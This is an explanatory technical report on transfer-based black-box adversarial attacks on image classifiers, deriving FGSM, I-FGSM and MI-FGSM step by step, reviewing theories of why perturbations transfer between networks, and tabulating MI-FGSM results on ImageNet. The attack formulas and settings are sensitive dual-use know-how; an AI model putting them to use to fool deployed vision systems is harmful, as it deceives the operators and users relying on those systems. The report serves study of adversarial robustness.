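# Transfer-based black-box adversarial attacks: MI-FGSM, NAA and SSA, and their use in simulating real-world attacks

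## How an attacker can fool a model without seeing inside it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person still sees the original content. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "washer" or "sled dog". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make such a network mislabel an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that maximised the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could fool another network trained on a different part of the data.

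The most direct ways of building an adversarial example require the network's internal weights, which the operator of a working system usually keeps private. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead builds the example on a network whose weights are available, called the surrogate model, and submits the finished image to the network they want to fool, called the target model (or, in many papers, the victim). The attack relies on transferability, the tendency of an example made on one model to fool another.

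This report focuses on three transfer methods. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the neuron attribution-based attack (NAA), and *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the spectrum simulation attack (SSA). All three modify the same short loop of calculations.

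### Loss, gradient, budget and success

A classifier computes one raw score for each label it knows. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the network's answer. The loss measures how badly that answer fits the true label. For an image x with true label y, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label:

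J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the true label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives it 1%. An attacker who wants a wrong answer therefore looks for a change to the image that raises the loss.

During training, engineers compute how the loss responds to each weight in the network and adjust the weights to lower it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each pixel value. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(x, y). It contains one number per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value raises the loss and negative if lowering it does. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size in this literature, has 268,203 such values. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the gradient for all of them in one backward pass.

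Without some limit the attacker could simply replace the picture. Most papers set the limit with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the ceiling on that change:

‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The usual budget is 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write this as 16/255. The norm doesn't limit how many values change, so an attacker may change all of them by 16. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments at or below this size on the grounds that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

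An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted attack may cause only a minor error on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of these experiments, because some of its thousand categories are nearly alike. Kurakin and colleagues point out that such an attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

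The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the tested model misclassifies. If the model mislabels 480 of 1,000 adversarial images, the rate is 48%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. An image that the model already misclassified before the attack would count as a success the attack didn't cause, so Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 images that all of their test models classified correctly.

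### What the attacker can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients, so their options depend on what the target returns and how often they can query it. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a software benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, distinguishes transfer-based attacks from two kinds of query-based attack.

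A score-based attack works when the target model returns confidence scores along with its label. The attacker submits a slightly altered image, compares the score of the right label with that of the highest-scoring wrong label, and keeps alterations that narrow the gap. The attacker repeats this until a wrong label scores highest.

Sometimes the target returns only a label. A decision-based attack can work with this by starting from an image that the model already misclassifies. The attacker moves that image step by step towards the original photograph and checks with each query that the label is still wrong. The aim is to get as close to the photograph as possible.

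In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example offline on the surrogate, without querying the target. The target receives only the finished image. Zheng and colleagues require only that the surrogate and target solve the same task; the two models' architectures may differ a great deal.

Whether a query attack is practical depends on the service and on how many queries the attack needs, and that number has been falling. Zhang and colleagues dismiss query attacks because real services do not allow queries in large numbers, which is too strong as a general rule. In the *BlackboxBench* tests, the most efficient score-based attacks were hybrids that used a surrogate to guess promising directions and queried the target only to refine the guess. Some attackers instead query the target first and train a surrogate on its answers, though Dong and colleagues object that this takes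 an enormous number of queries on a dataset the size of ImageNet. Papers also differ on what "black-box" means. Zheng and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box, but they mention a survey that reserves the term for query attacks and lists transfer separately, so a "black-box success rate" may describe different situations in different papers.

MI-FGSM, NAA and SSA are black-box attacks, but they compute gradients at every step. They take these gradients from the surrogate, which the attacker owns and can differentiate at will, and none from the target. Long and colleagues write θ for the target's weights and φ for the surrogate's, and every gradient in their algorithm contains φ. A transfer attack is in effect a white-box attack on the surrogate, made in the hope that the target shares the same weakness. The glossary of Wang and colleagues could easily leave readers with the common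 but mistaken idea that transfer attacks use no gradients, since it gives use of the gradient as a key criterion for telling white-box from black-box attacks.

### One signed step: FGSM

The simplest way to use the surrogate's gradient is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Its formula follows from one approximation. Write δ for the perturbation and g for the gradient at the original image. For small changes the loss behaves roughly like a straight line:

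J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. Each term involves only its own pixel value, so the attacker can treat them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε; where it is negative, to lower it by the full ε. Only the sign of the gradient enters into the choice, which gives

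x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The same approximation explains why such small changes can have such a large effect. If the entries of the gradient have an average size of m and the image has n values, the loss rises by about ε·m·n. If m is one millionth, changing any single pixel value barely affects the loss. But with ε = 16 and 268,203 values, the loss still rises by about 4.3, which is enough to lower the probability of the true label from 90% to roughly 1%. These figures are only illustrative and assume that the linear approximation holds over the whole change. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its signs agree with the gradient only about half the time, so the contributions tend to cancel.

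The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Using FGSM to change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate to 99%. The researchers argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way.

That broader claim has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crossed many of the small regions within which a network is linear, tending to cross more of them than a line in a random direction did. The network's response is therefore not linear between the two images, so the derivation above motivates the formula but doesn't prove that it finds the best perturbation. The attack can still work because it only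 needs the gradient's signs to stay roughly right over the length of the step, which is a weaker condition than linearity. But the signs become less reliable as the step gets longer. When Dong and colleagues increased the perturbation budget in a white-box test, FGSM's success rate eventually fell, which they attributed to the linear assumption.

### Several small steps: I-FGSM

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues proposed this as the "basic iterative method"; most later papers call it I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. Starting from x₀ = x, the attacker repeats

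xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

for T iterations, where α is the step size. The clip operation pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the range of 0 to 255. The standard settings are ε = 16, T = 10 and α = ε/T = 1.6, and the main experiments on MI-FGSM, NAA and SSA all use them. With these numbers ten steps can never add up to more than 16, so the limit on the total change takes care of itself. The original settings were different. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per step, for 20 steps at this budget, and there the clipping does real work.

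In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

FGSM moves practically every pixel value by the full 16. I-FGSM moves a value that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign through all ten iterations. If the sign is positive six times and negative four times, the value ends up just 3.2 from where it began. The resulting perturbation follows the surrogate's loss much more closely, and I-FGSM fools the surrogate nearly every time. This close fit is a drawback in a transfer attack, because an image fitted so tightly to one network tends to fool other networks less often.

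### Where MI-FGSM, NAA and SSA change the loop

Each iteration of I-FGSM feeds the current image to the surrogate, differentiates the cross-entropy loss, and updates the image using the sign of the latest gradient. Zheng and colleagues built the transfer part of their software around these three steps, so a user can replace one without changing the others. MI-FGSM, NAA and SSA each change a different step.

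| Method | Image fed to the surrogate | Quantity differentiated | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Current image | Cross-entropy loss | Sign of the latest gradient |
| MI-FGSM | Current image | Cross-entropy loss | Sign of a running total of gradients |
| NAA | Current image | Weighted contribution of neurons in a middle layer to the output | Same as MI-FGSM, but subtracting the step |
| SSA | Several copies with randomly altered frequencies | Cross-entropy loss, with gradients averaged over the copies | Same as I-FGSM or MI-FGSM |

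NAA's update has a minus sign because it steps against the gradient to lower a measure of how much the internal features support the network's answer, whereas the other attacks raise the loss.

The last column also shows that these methods can be combined. Zhang and colleagues use MI-FGSM (which they call MIM) as the optimiser inside NAA, so their comparison of NAA with MI-FGSM tests two objectives under the same update rule. Long and colleagues build the basic version of SSA on I-FGSM, calling it S²I-FGSM, and add momentum to get S²I-MI-FGSM. Later work usually runs SSA with momentum. For example, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which calls the method SSM, uses MI-FGSM as the default update rule both for attacks that transform the input and for attacks that replace the loss. In one comparison by Long and colleagues, momentum raised SSA's average success rate by more than 20 percentage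 points, so a result reported for "SSA" is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

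## Why an example made for one network fools another

Szegedy and colleagues expected the smallest perturbation that fools one network to be an accident of its training run and not to fool others. To test this, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial examples on one network, using the smallest change they could find, and gave them to a network trained on the other half. That network misclassified only 5% to 8% of them, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from about 6% of the pixel range to 10%, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused errors in under 3% of cases.

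An explanation of transfer has to cover why changing an input in a direction found on one network also fools another, and why fooling the second network usually takes a larger change.

### Decision boundaries that lie close together

A decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where a network's predicted label changes. The smallest successful perturbation puts an image just past the surrogate's boundary. If the target's boundary is slightly further out, that image fails to fool the target, but a larger perturbation in the same direction succeeds.

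In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in five large ImageNet networks. Untargeted examples made on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time, but their average change of 23 was larger than the usual budget of 16 allows. Random noise of about that size caused errors on 14% to 33% of the images. Perturbations of only 1 to 2 still fooled the surrogate every time, but they fooled the other networks only 0% to 16% of the time.

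They then altered a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along the gradient of a network called VGG-16 and the other random, and mapped how each network labelled the results. The boundaries around the correct label nearly coincided for all five networks. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region, where it gave a wrong answer and the others didn't. An attack that stops in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may explain why the smallest perturbations transfer so badly. The map covers one image and one plane through a space of many thousands of dimensions, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

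*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distances between different models' decision boundaries, on MNIST and on a set of Android malware. It used the L2 norm, the straight-line length of the perturbation. For two neural networks trained on digits, an image had to move 1.64 on average in the adversarial direction to reach the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from that point. The attack moved images by 5, far enough to cross both boundaries. The boundaries of different kinds of model were also close together in random directions and in the direction of real images from another class. This suggests that the models had learned similar functions overall, and that adversarial directions are those in which the boundary is nearest.

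Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions two networks share. If a step along the gradient raises the loss by five times as much as is needed for a mistake, a direction that achieves only a fifth of the best possible rise is enough. They proved that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that each achieve at least a share α of the best rise is 1/α², rounded down (and never more than the number of pixel values). For α = 1/5, that gives 25 directions. More directions work when an attack overshoots by more, so two networks are more likely to have some in common.

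In their digit experiments, they found about 44 such directions per image on a simple fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Perturbations drawn at random from the space these directions span fooled the target 89% of the time. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, are much closer to the classifiers in the rest of this literature. For two of these, they found 15 directions, of which only about two transferred. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions therefore comes from an easy case. It also depends on allowing large perturbations, since an L2 length of 5 changes each MNIST pixel by about 18% of its range on average. Later evidence is mixed. *PubDef* (2023) took 264 adversarial versions of each of several small colour photographs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most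 of the variation in a set of points. It found some evidence of a low-dimensional shared space, but only for examples made on adversarially trained surrogates.

### Features that people cannot see

Close boundaries explain how an example transfers, but not why separate training runs put the boundaries in nearly the same place. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) traces the earliest answer to Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed that networks behave almost linearly and learn similar functions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary image collections contain patterns that people can't perceive but that predict the label. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for using these patterns, and another network trained on similar images will probably learn them too.

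Their definitions are for a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but fails the second is useful but non-robust. "Has floppy ears" would probably survive a change of 16 per pixel, while a faint texture more common in photographs of dogs might not. On this account, an adversarial perturbation erases the faint evidence for the right class and adds faint evidence for another.

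The paper's best-known experiment tests whether such evidence is real. The researchers took each training image, say a dog, and used an ordinary classifier to compute a small perturbation that made the classifier label it "cat". They changed the image's label in the dataset to "cat" too. To a person, the resulting dataset looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested that network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

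The new network learned to classify real images, which it should not have been able to do if adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy when the researchers picked the new labels at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

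With random relabelling, a perturbation towards "cat" might also add faint visible cat features that the network could learn from. In a stricter version, the researchers relabelled every image in a class as the same other class, so that all dogs were labelled "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn to call dogs cats and fail on the real test images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset, which the network could only have reached by using the imperceptible patterns, even though visible shapes consistently pointed to a wrong answer.

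Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50 network. The better an architecture did on the real test set, the more often adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. A correlation across five architectures is weak evidence, but a response by Preetum Nakkiran, which the paper cites, adds support. Nakkiran deliberately constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and found that a network trained on them in the same way did not become a good classifier. Whether perturbations transfer therefore seems to depend on whether they carry information about the classes.

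Nakkiran's result also shows that not every adversarial example depends on shared features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Liu and colleagues' hole in VGG-16 looks like one of these. An attack on a surrogate can succeed by exploiting either shared features or a bug, and the attacker can't tell which from the surrogate's loss alone.

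*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, to the word "features". It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This matters for understanding what the patterns are, but less for explaining transfer, because the surrogate and target are normally both classifiers trained on labelled photographs. For an example to transfer, they only need to have learned the same patterns from that kind of training.

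### What the gradients of the two networks determine

The accounts so far don't say how much damage a given perturbation will do to a given target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an estimate by applying the straight-line approximation behind FGSM to the target's loss instead of the surrogate's. Let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient, g the target's, and δ the perturbation that the attacker computed from ĝ. Then

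rise in the target's loss ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ gᵢ

This sum is the inner product of the perturbation and the target's gradient. The attacker chooses δ and has no influence over g.

Take an image with just three pixel values, and suppose that the gradients are

surrogate: ĝ = (2, −1, 2)
target: g = (1, 2, 2)

Suppose the loss gradient over three pixels is (2, −1, 2) on the surrogate and (1, 2, 2) on the target. FGSM uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so the perturbation is (ε, −ε, ε). This raises the surrogate's loss by 2ε + 1ε + 2ε = 5ε, but the target's by only 1ε − 2ε + 2ε = ε. A white-box attack would use the signs of the target's own gradient and raise its loss by 5ε. The transfer attack achieves a fifth of that because the two gradients have opposite signs at the second pixel. If the target's second entry were 3, the transfer attack would gain nothing, and if it were 4, the attack would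 make the target more confident in the right answer.

With an L2 budget the result takes a neater form. The best perturbation then points straight along ĝ, and

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Both gradients in the example have length 3 and their inner product is 4, so the cosine is 4/9. The transfer attack gets 44% of the white-box rise under this budget.

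In the formula, the cosine measures alignment and depends on both networks, while the gradient size depends only on the target. A poorly aligned surrogate can therefore still produce a successful attack if the target's gradient is large. If the target's gradient in the example were (5, 10, 10), the same badly aligned FGSM step would raise its loss by 5ε, as much as it does on the surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues add a third influence, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of the same data. People often describe this as smoothness, but that is not how the paper defines it. The variance doesn't appear in the formula above. It matters because the attacker climbs the surrogate's loss surface to reach a peak, and if retraining the surrogate would have moved that peak, it is probably not a peak for the target.

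They tested this by telling handwritten 8s from 9s and by detecting Android malware. For the digits, they trained the target and surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images. Alignment correlated with the ratio of black-box to white-box error. Targets with stronger regularisation (a penalty in training that keeps the learned function simple) had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. More strongly regularised surrogates produced examples that transferred better, even when the surrogate had only a fifth of its training data. These comparisons of simpler and more complex models are valid only between models of the same type, such as two neural networks that differ in regularisation.

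The theory does less well on ImageNet, which is a harder test. Liu and colleagues measured the cosines between the gradients of their five networks and got averages of 0.01 to 0.04, which means the gradients are almost perpendicular. Taken literally, the formula implies that a transfer attack should achieve 1% to 4% of the white-box effect, yet examples made for one of these networks fooled the others most of the time.

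Part of the answer is that even a small cosine can be well above chance in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, so an average of 0.02 is about ten times what chance would give. (The true chance level is somewhat higher because the gradients at neighbouring pixels aren't independent.) But this can't explain a gap of that size by itself. Liu and colleagues also took these gradients at the original image, while their perturbations were large. In their map of the anemone fish, moving the image against VGG-16's gradient also reached the boundary much sooner than moving it at random, even though this at first makes the right answer more probable, and a straight-line approximation can't produce that result. The first-order argument is therefore reliable for a single small step, or for simple models,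 but only partly explains why large perturbations transfer between deep networks.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attacker running I-FGSM adjusts an image's pixel values to fool a surrogate network and hopes the result also fools a new network, much as an engineer adjusts a network's weights to fit training images and hopes it works on new images. Success on the surrogate corresponds to training accuracy, and transfer corresponds to test accuracy. An attack whose images always fool the surrogate but rarely fool the target has overfitted to the surrogate.

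The analogy with overfitting suggests ways to improve transfer. More training data usually reduces overfitting, and an attacker can similarly use more surrogates. Liu and colleagues attacked four of their networks at once and tested on the fifth. The fifth network classified at most 6% of the images correctly, compared with 5% to 39% for attacks on one surrogate, even though the perturbations were smaller (an average change of 17 instead of 23). The three methods in this report can also be seen as remedies for overfitting when only one surrogate is available. MI-FGSM uses momentum to keep the update from following every local irregularity in the loss, NAA attacks internal features that other networks are likely to share, and SSA varies image frequencies because networks differ in which ones they depend on.

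A long-standing idea about training is that networks generalise better when they settle in a flat minimum, a broad valley of the loss where small changes make little difference. An attacker maximises the loss, so the counterpart is a flat maximum. In a simplified example, the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of height 6, which falls to 1 within half a unit, and a broad hill of height 4, which is still at 3.5 after two units. The target's loss has the same shape but sits one unit to the side, and the target errs wherever its loss exceeds 2. An ordinary attack reaches the narrow peak and fails on the target, while an attack that reaches the top of the hill succeeds because the target's loss there is still above 2.

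A method called reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) turns this into an objective. Instead of making the loss high at one point, the attacker makes it high at the worst point in a neighbourhood of radius r:

maximise over δ the value of: min over ‖u‖ ≤ r of J(x + δ + u, y)

Each iteration first searches for the nearby shift u that most weakens the attack, then improves δ against that shift. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that an attacker who optimizes only for flatness may settle in a flat region where the loss is too low to fool any network.

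The reasoning also has a gap, because the attacker needs a loss that stays high when the network changes, while RAP controls how the loss changes when the image moves. The two are linked in the example above only because the target's loss surface is assumed to be a shifted copy of the surrogate's.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) addresses this gap in theory by showing that flatness on the surrogates improves transfer, provided that the difference between the surrogates and the target is limited. Its experiments support this result. Its attack, which searches for the worst nearby point separately for each surrogate, also transferred better than versions that applied one common shift to all of them.

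*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) measured both flatness and transfer success. It added the same modification to five quite different attacks, including MI-FGSM, and each time the loss surface around the example became flatter and the average success rate on nine ordinary models rose. The comparison is valid only between each attack and its modified version, so it doesn't establish that the flattest attack overall transfers best. It also doesn't separate the effect of flatness from the effects of anything else the modification changed. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) likewise reports that its own attack reaches flatter peaks than its competitors, judging by loss plots for four images, and transfers better. Much of the support for flat maxima comes from papers that propose an attack and find that it transfers better and that its examples lie in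 flatter regions. These results fit the hypothesis, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only flatness.

### When transfer should fail

In all of these accounts, transfer depends on what two networks have in common, so it should weaken as they share less. Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which it disappears. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell 3s from 7s. Adversarial examples transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in each image so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two values now identified the digit, but a linear model can't compute a product. Small perturbations could still fool each model, but those made for one didn't fool the other. Two models can therefore both be vulnerable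 without sharing weaknesses, at least in an artificial task designed to produce that result.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that related architectures have similar perturbations. But a surrogate related to the target doesn't always give the attacker an advantage. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the examples made on VGG-16, and 18% and 21% of those made on two larger ResNets, so VGG-16 was as good a surrogate as the networks from ResNet-50's own family.

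All five of those networks were convolutional. The drop is much clearer for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute relations between them. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that RAP fooled the convolutional network MobileNet 89% of the time but the transformer ViT-B/16 only 24% of the time. PGN, another attack that seeks flat maxima, fooled them 86% and 51% of the time. An attack can look nearly perfect or fairly poor depending on which targets the tester picks. A flat maximum on the surrogate doesn't make up for a large difference in architecture.

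Training data can matter more than architecture. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples with enlarged perturbations for one digit network and tested them on two others. A network with different layer sizes but the same training images misclassified 98% of them, while one with the same layer sizes, trained on the other half of the images, misclassified 43%. Both halves came from the same collection, so transfer would probably drop further if the target were trained on another kind of image, since the two networks would then share fewer non-robust features. Attacks can still transfer without shared training data, as they did in the digit and malware experiments of Demontis and colleagues, where the surrogates were trained on none of the target's data.

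Preprocessing should have a similar effect. If a system resizes or blurs an image before classifying it, the relevant gradient in the first-order argument is that of the whole pipeline. For example, if the system averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, a perturbation of +16 on one pixel and −16 on the other vanishes, while +16 on both passes through unchanged. An attacker whose surrogate lacks that step has no reason to prefer the second pattern.

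Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, are the hardest to transfer, even between similar networks. When Liu and colleagues made targeted examples using a single surrogate, the surrogate returned the chosen label for every image, but the other networks returned it for 0% to 4% of them. Larger perturbations didn't make the attacks transfer better.

Untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones, largely because of the geometry of the label regions. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the correct label, and the edges of that region nearly coincide across networks. Beyond those edges, networks often assign different labels. Among images that fooled two of the networks at once, the two gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases. A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular wrong label, which may be smaller or in a different place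 on another network. Some directions never reach that region. In the planes that Liu and colleagues mapped, at most 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels appeared. This is also why their one-step targeted attacks failed about 99% of the time even on the network they were made for.

These results count somewhat against the non-robust features account. If a perturbation towards "cat" adds real evidence for cats to the image, other networks should tend to label it "cat". The account could still be right if the evidence is enough to lower the score of the right label but not enough to raise "cat" above the 998 other wrong ones, which is much harder on ImageNet than among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The experiments with several surrogates support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues targeted one label on four networks together, the fifth returned it for 11% to 46% of the images. For a surrogate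 set that excluded ResNet-101, they also mapped the region where each network returned the target label. ResNet-101's region was in almost the same place as those of the other four networks, but much smaller.

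## MI-FGSM: adding momentum to the update

Dong and colleagues kept I-FGSM's loop but replaced the latest gradient with a running total of all the gradients so far. They took the idea from momentum, a standard technique for training networks in which each update keeps part of the previous direction.

### The algorithm line by line

The attacker needs a surrogate, an image x with its true label y, and three settings: the budget ε, the number of iterations T and a decay factor μ. The step size is α = ε/T. The running total g₀ starts at zero and the image x₀ is the original photograph. In each iteration, the attacker does three things:

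1. Feed xₜ to the surrogate and compute the gradient ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y).
2. Divide this gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and add the result to μ times the old total:

   gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the new total:

   xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The image after T iterations is the adversarial example. As in I-FGSM, this step size keeps the total change within ε, though implementations still clip values that leave the valid pixel range. With μ = 0, the method is I-FGSM.

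In the total g, a gradient from k iterations ago has a weight of μᵏ, so with μ = 0.5 a gradient from three iterations ago counts for an eighth as much as the newest one. With the standard setting, μ = 1, nothing decays and g is the sum of all the normalised gradients.

MI-FGSM adds gradients before it takes the sign, so without the division in step 2, a gradient a hundred times larger would count a hundred times as much. I-FGSM doesn't need the division because it takes the sign of each gradient separately, and the sign doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Dong and colleagues normalised the gradients because they noticed that the scale varied between iterations.

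Cross-entropy loss makes such variation likely. Its derivative with respect to the true label's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of the true label. If the surrogate initially gives the true label a probability of 99%, the derivative's size is 0.01. Once the attack has pushed the probability down to 1%, the size is 0.99, and the gradient at the pixels tends to grow along with it. Without normalisation, the late gradients would outweigh the early ones. With it, every iteration contributes the same total amount, so the attack accumulates directions and not raw values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out. Dong and colleagues note that any other measure of length would also work in place of the L1 norm.

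### Two steps on three pixels

In this example, the image has three pixel values, μ is 1 and α is 1.6. The first two normalised gradients are (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.5, 0.3).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First normalised gradient | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total change after step 1, both methods | +1.6 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Second normalised gradient | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
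| MI-FGSM's running total | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total change after step 2, I-FGSM | 0 | −3.2 | +3.2 |
| Total change after step 2, MI-FGSM | +3.2 | −3.2 | +3.2 |

The first step is the same for both methods because the running total holds only one gradient. At the second step, the gradient at pixel 1 is negative, so I-FGSM moves that pixel back to where it started. MI-FGSM adds −0.2 to the earlier 0.6 and gets 0.4, which is still positive, so it increases the pixel again.

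MI-FGSM does change a pixel's direction if the gradient there reverses strongly enough. If the second gradient had been (−0.7, −0.2, 0.1), the total at pixel 1 would be −0.1 and the pixel would move back. With the gradients in the table, any μ below one third would also reverse pixel 1. The final step still does not depend on the size of each total, so pixel 2 moves no further than the others although its total is twice as large.

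### Results on ImageNet

Dong and colleagues tested FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images and seven networks, with ε = 16, ten iterations and μ = 1. Four of the networks had ordinary training, and the other three had ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training images, including some made on other networks. The table gives the success rates of adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, with the adversarially trained models in the last three rows.

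| Tested model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-v3, ens3 | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-v3, ens4 | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ens | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

I-FGSM is much better than FGSM on the surrogate but worse on every other network. MI-FGSM matches I-FGSM on the surrogate and has roughly double its success rate on the other networks. The researchers repeated the test with the other three ordinary networks as surrogates, for a total of 24 pairs of surrogate and target. MI-FGSM more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate in 20 of them and raised it by at least 80% in the other four.

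The success rate also depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Examples generated on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 48.8% of the time, while examples generated on Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 65.6% of the time. Even with the best surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the strongest adversarially trained model on only 15.7% of images. Dong and colleagues call the single-surrogate attack ineffective against such models.

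Other researchers have approximately reproduced these results. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, used the same settings on their own selection of 1,000 images. Their adversarial examples, made on Inception-v3, had a 43.6% success rate against Inception-v4, about five percentage points lower than the original result.

### What explains the improvement

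Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The success rate on each of the other ordinary networks rose until μ was about 1 and then fell. Large values may do badly because they give the earliest gradients too much weight. With μ = 2 and ten iterations, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the final total, and the other nine have a combined weight of 511. The attack then largely repeats the direction of its first step, which makes it resemble FGSM.

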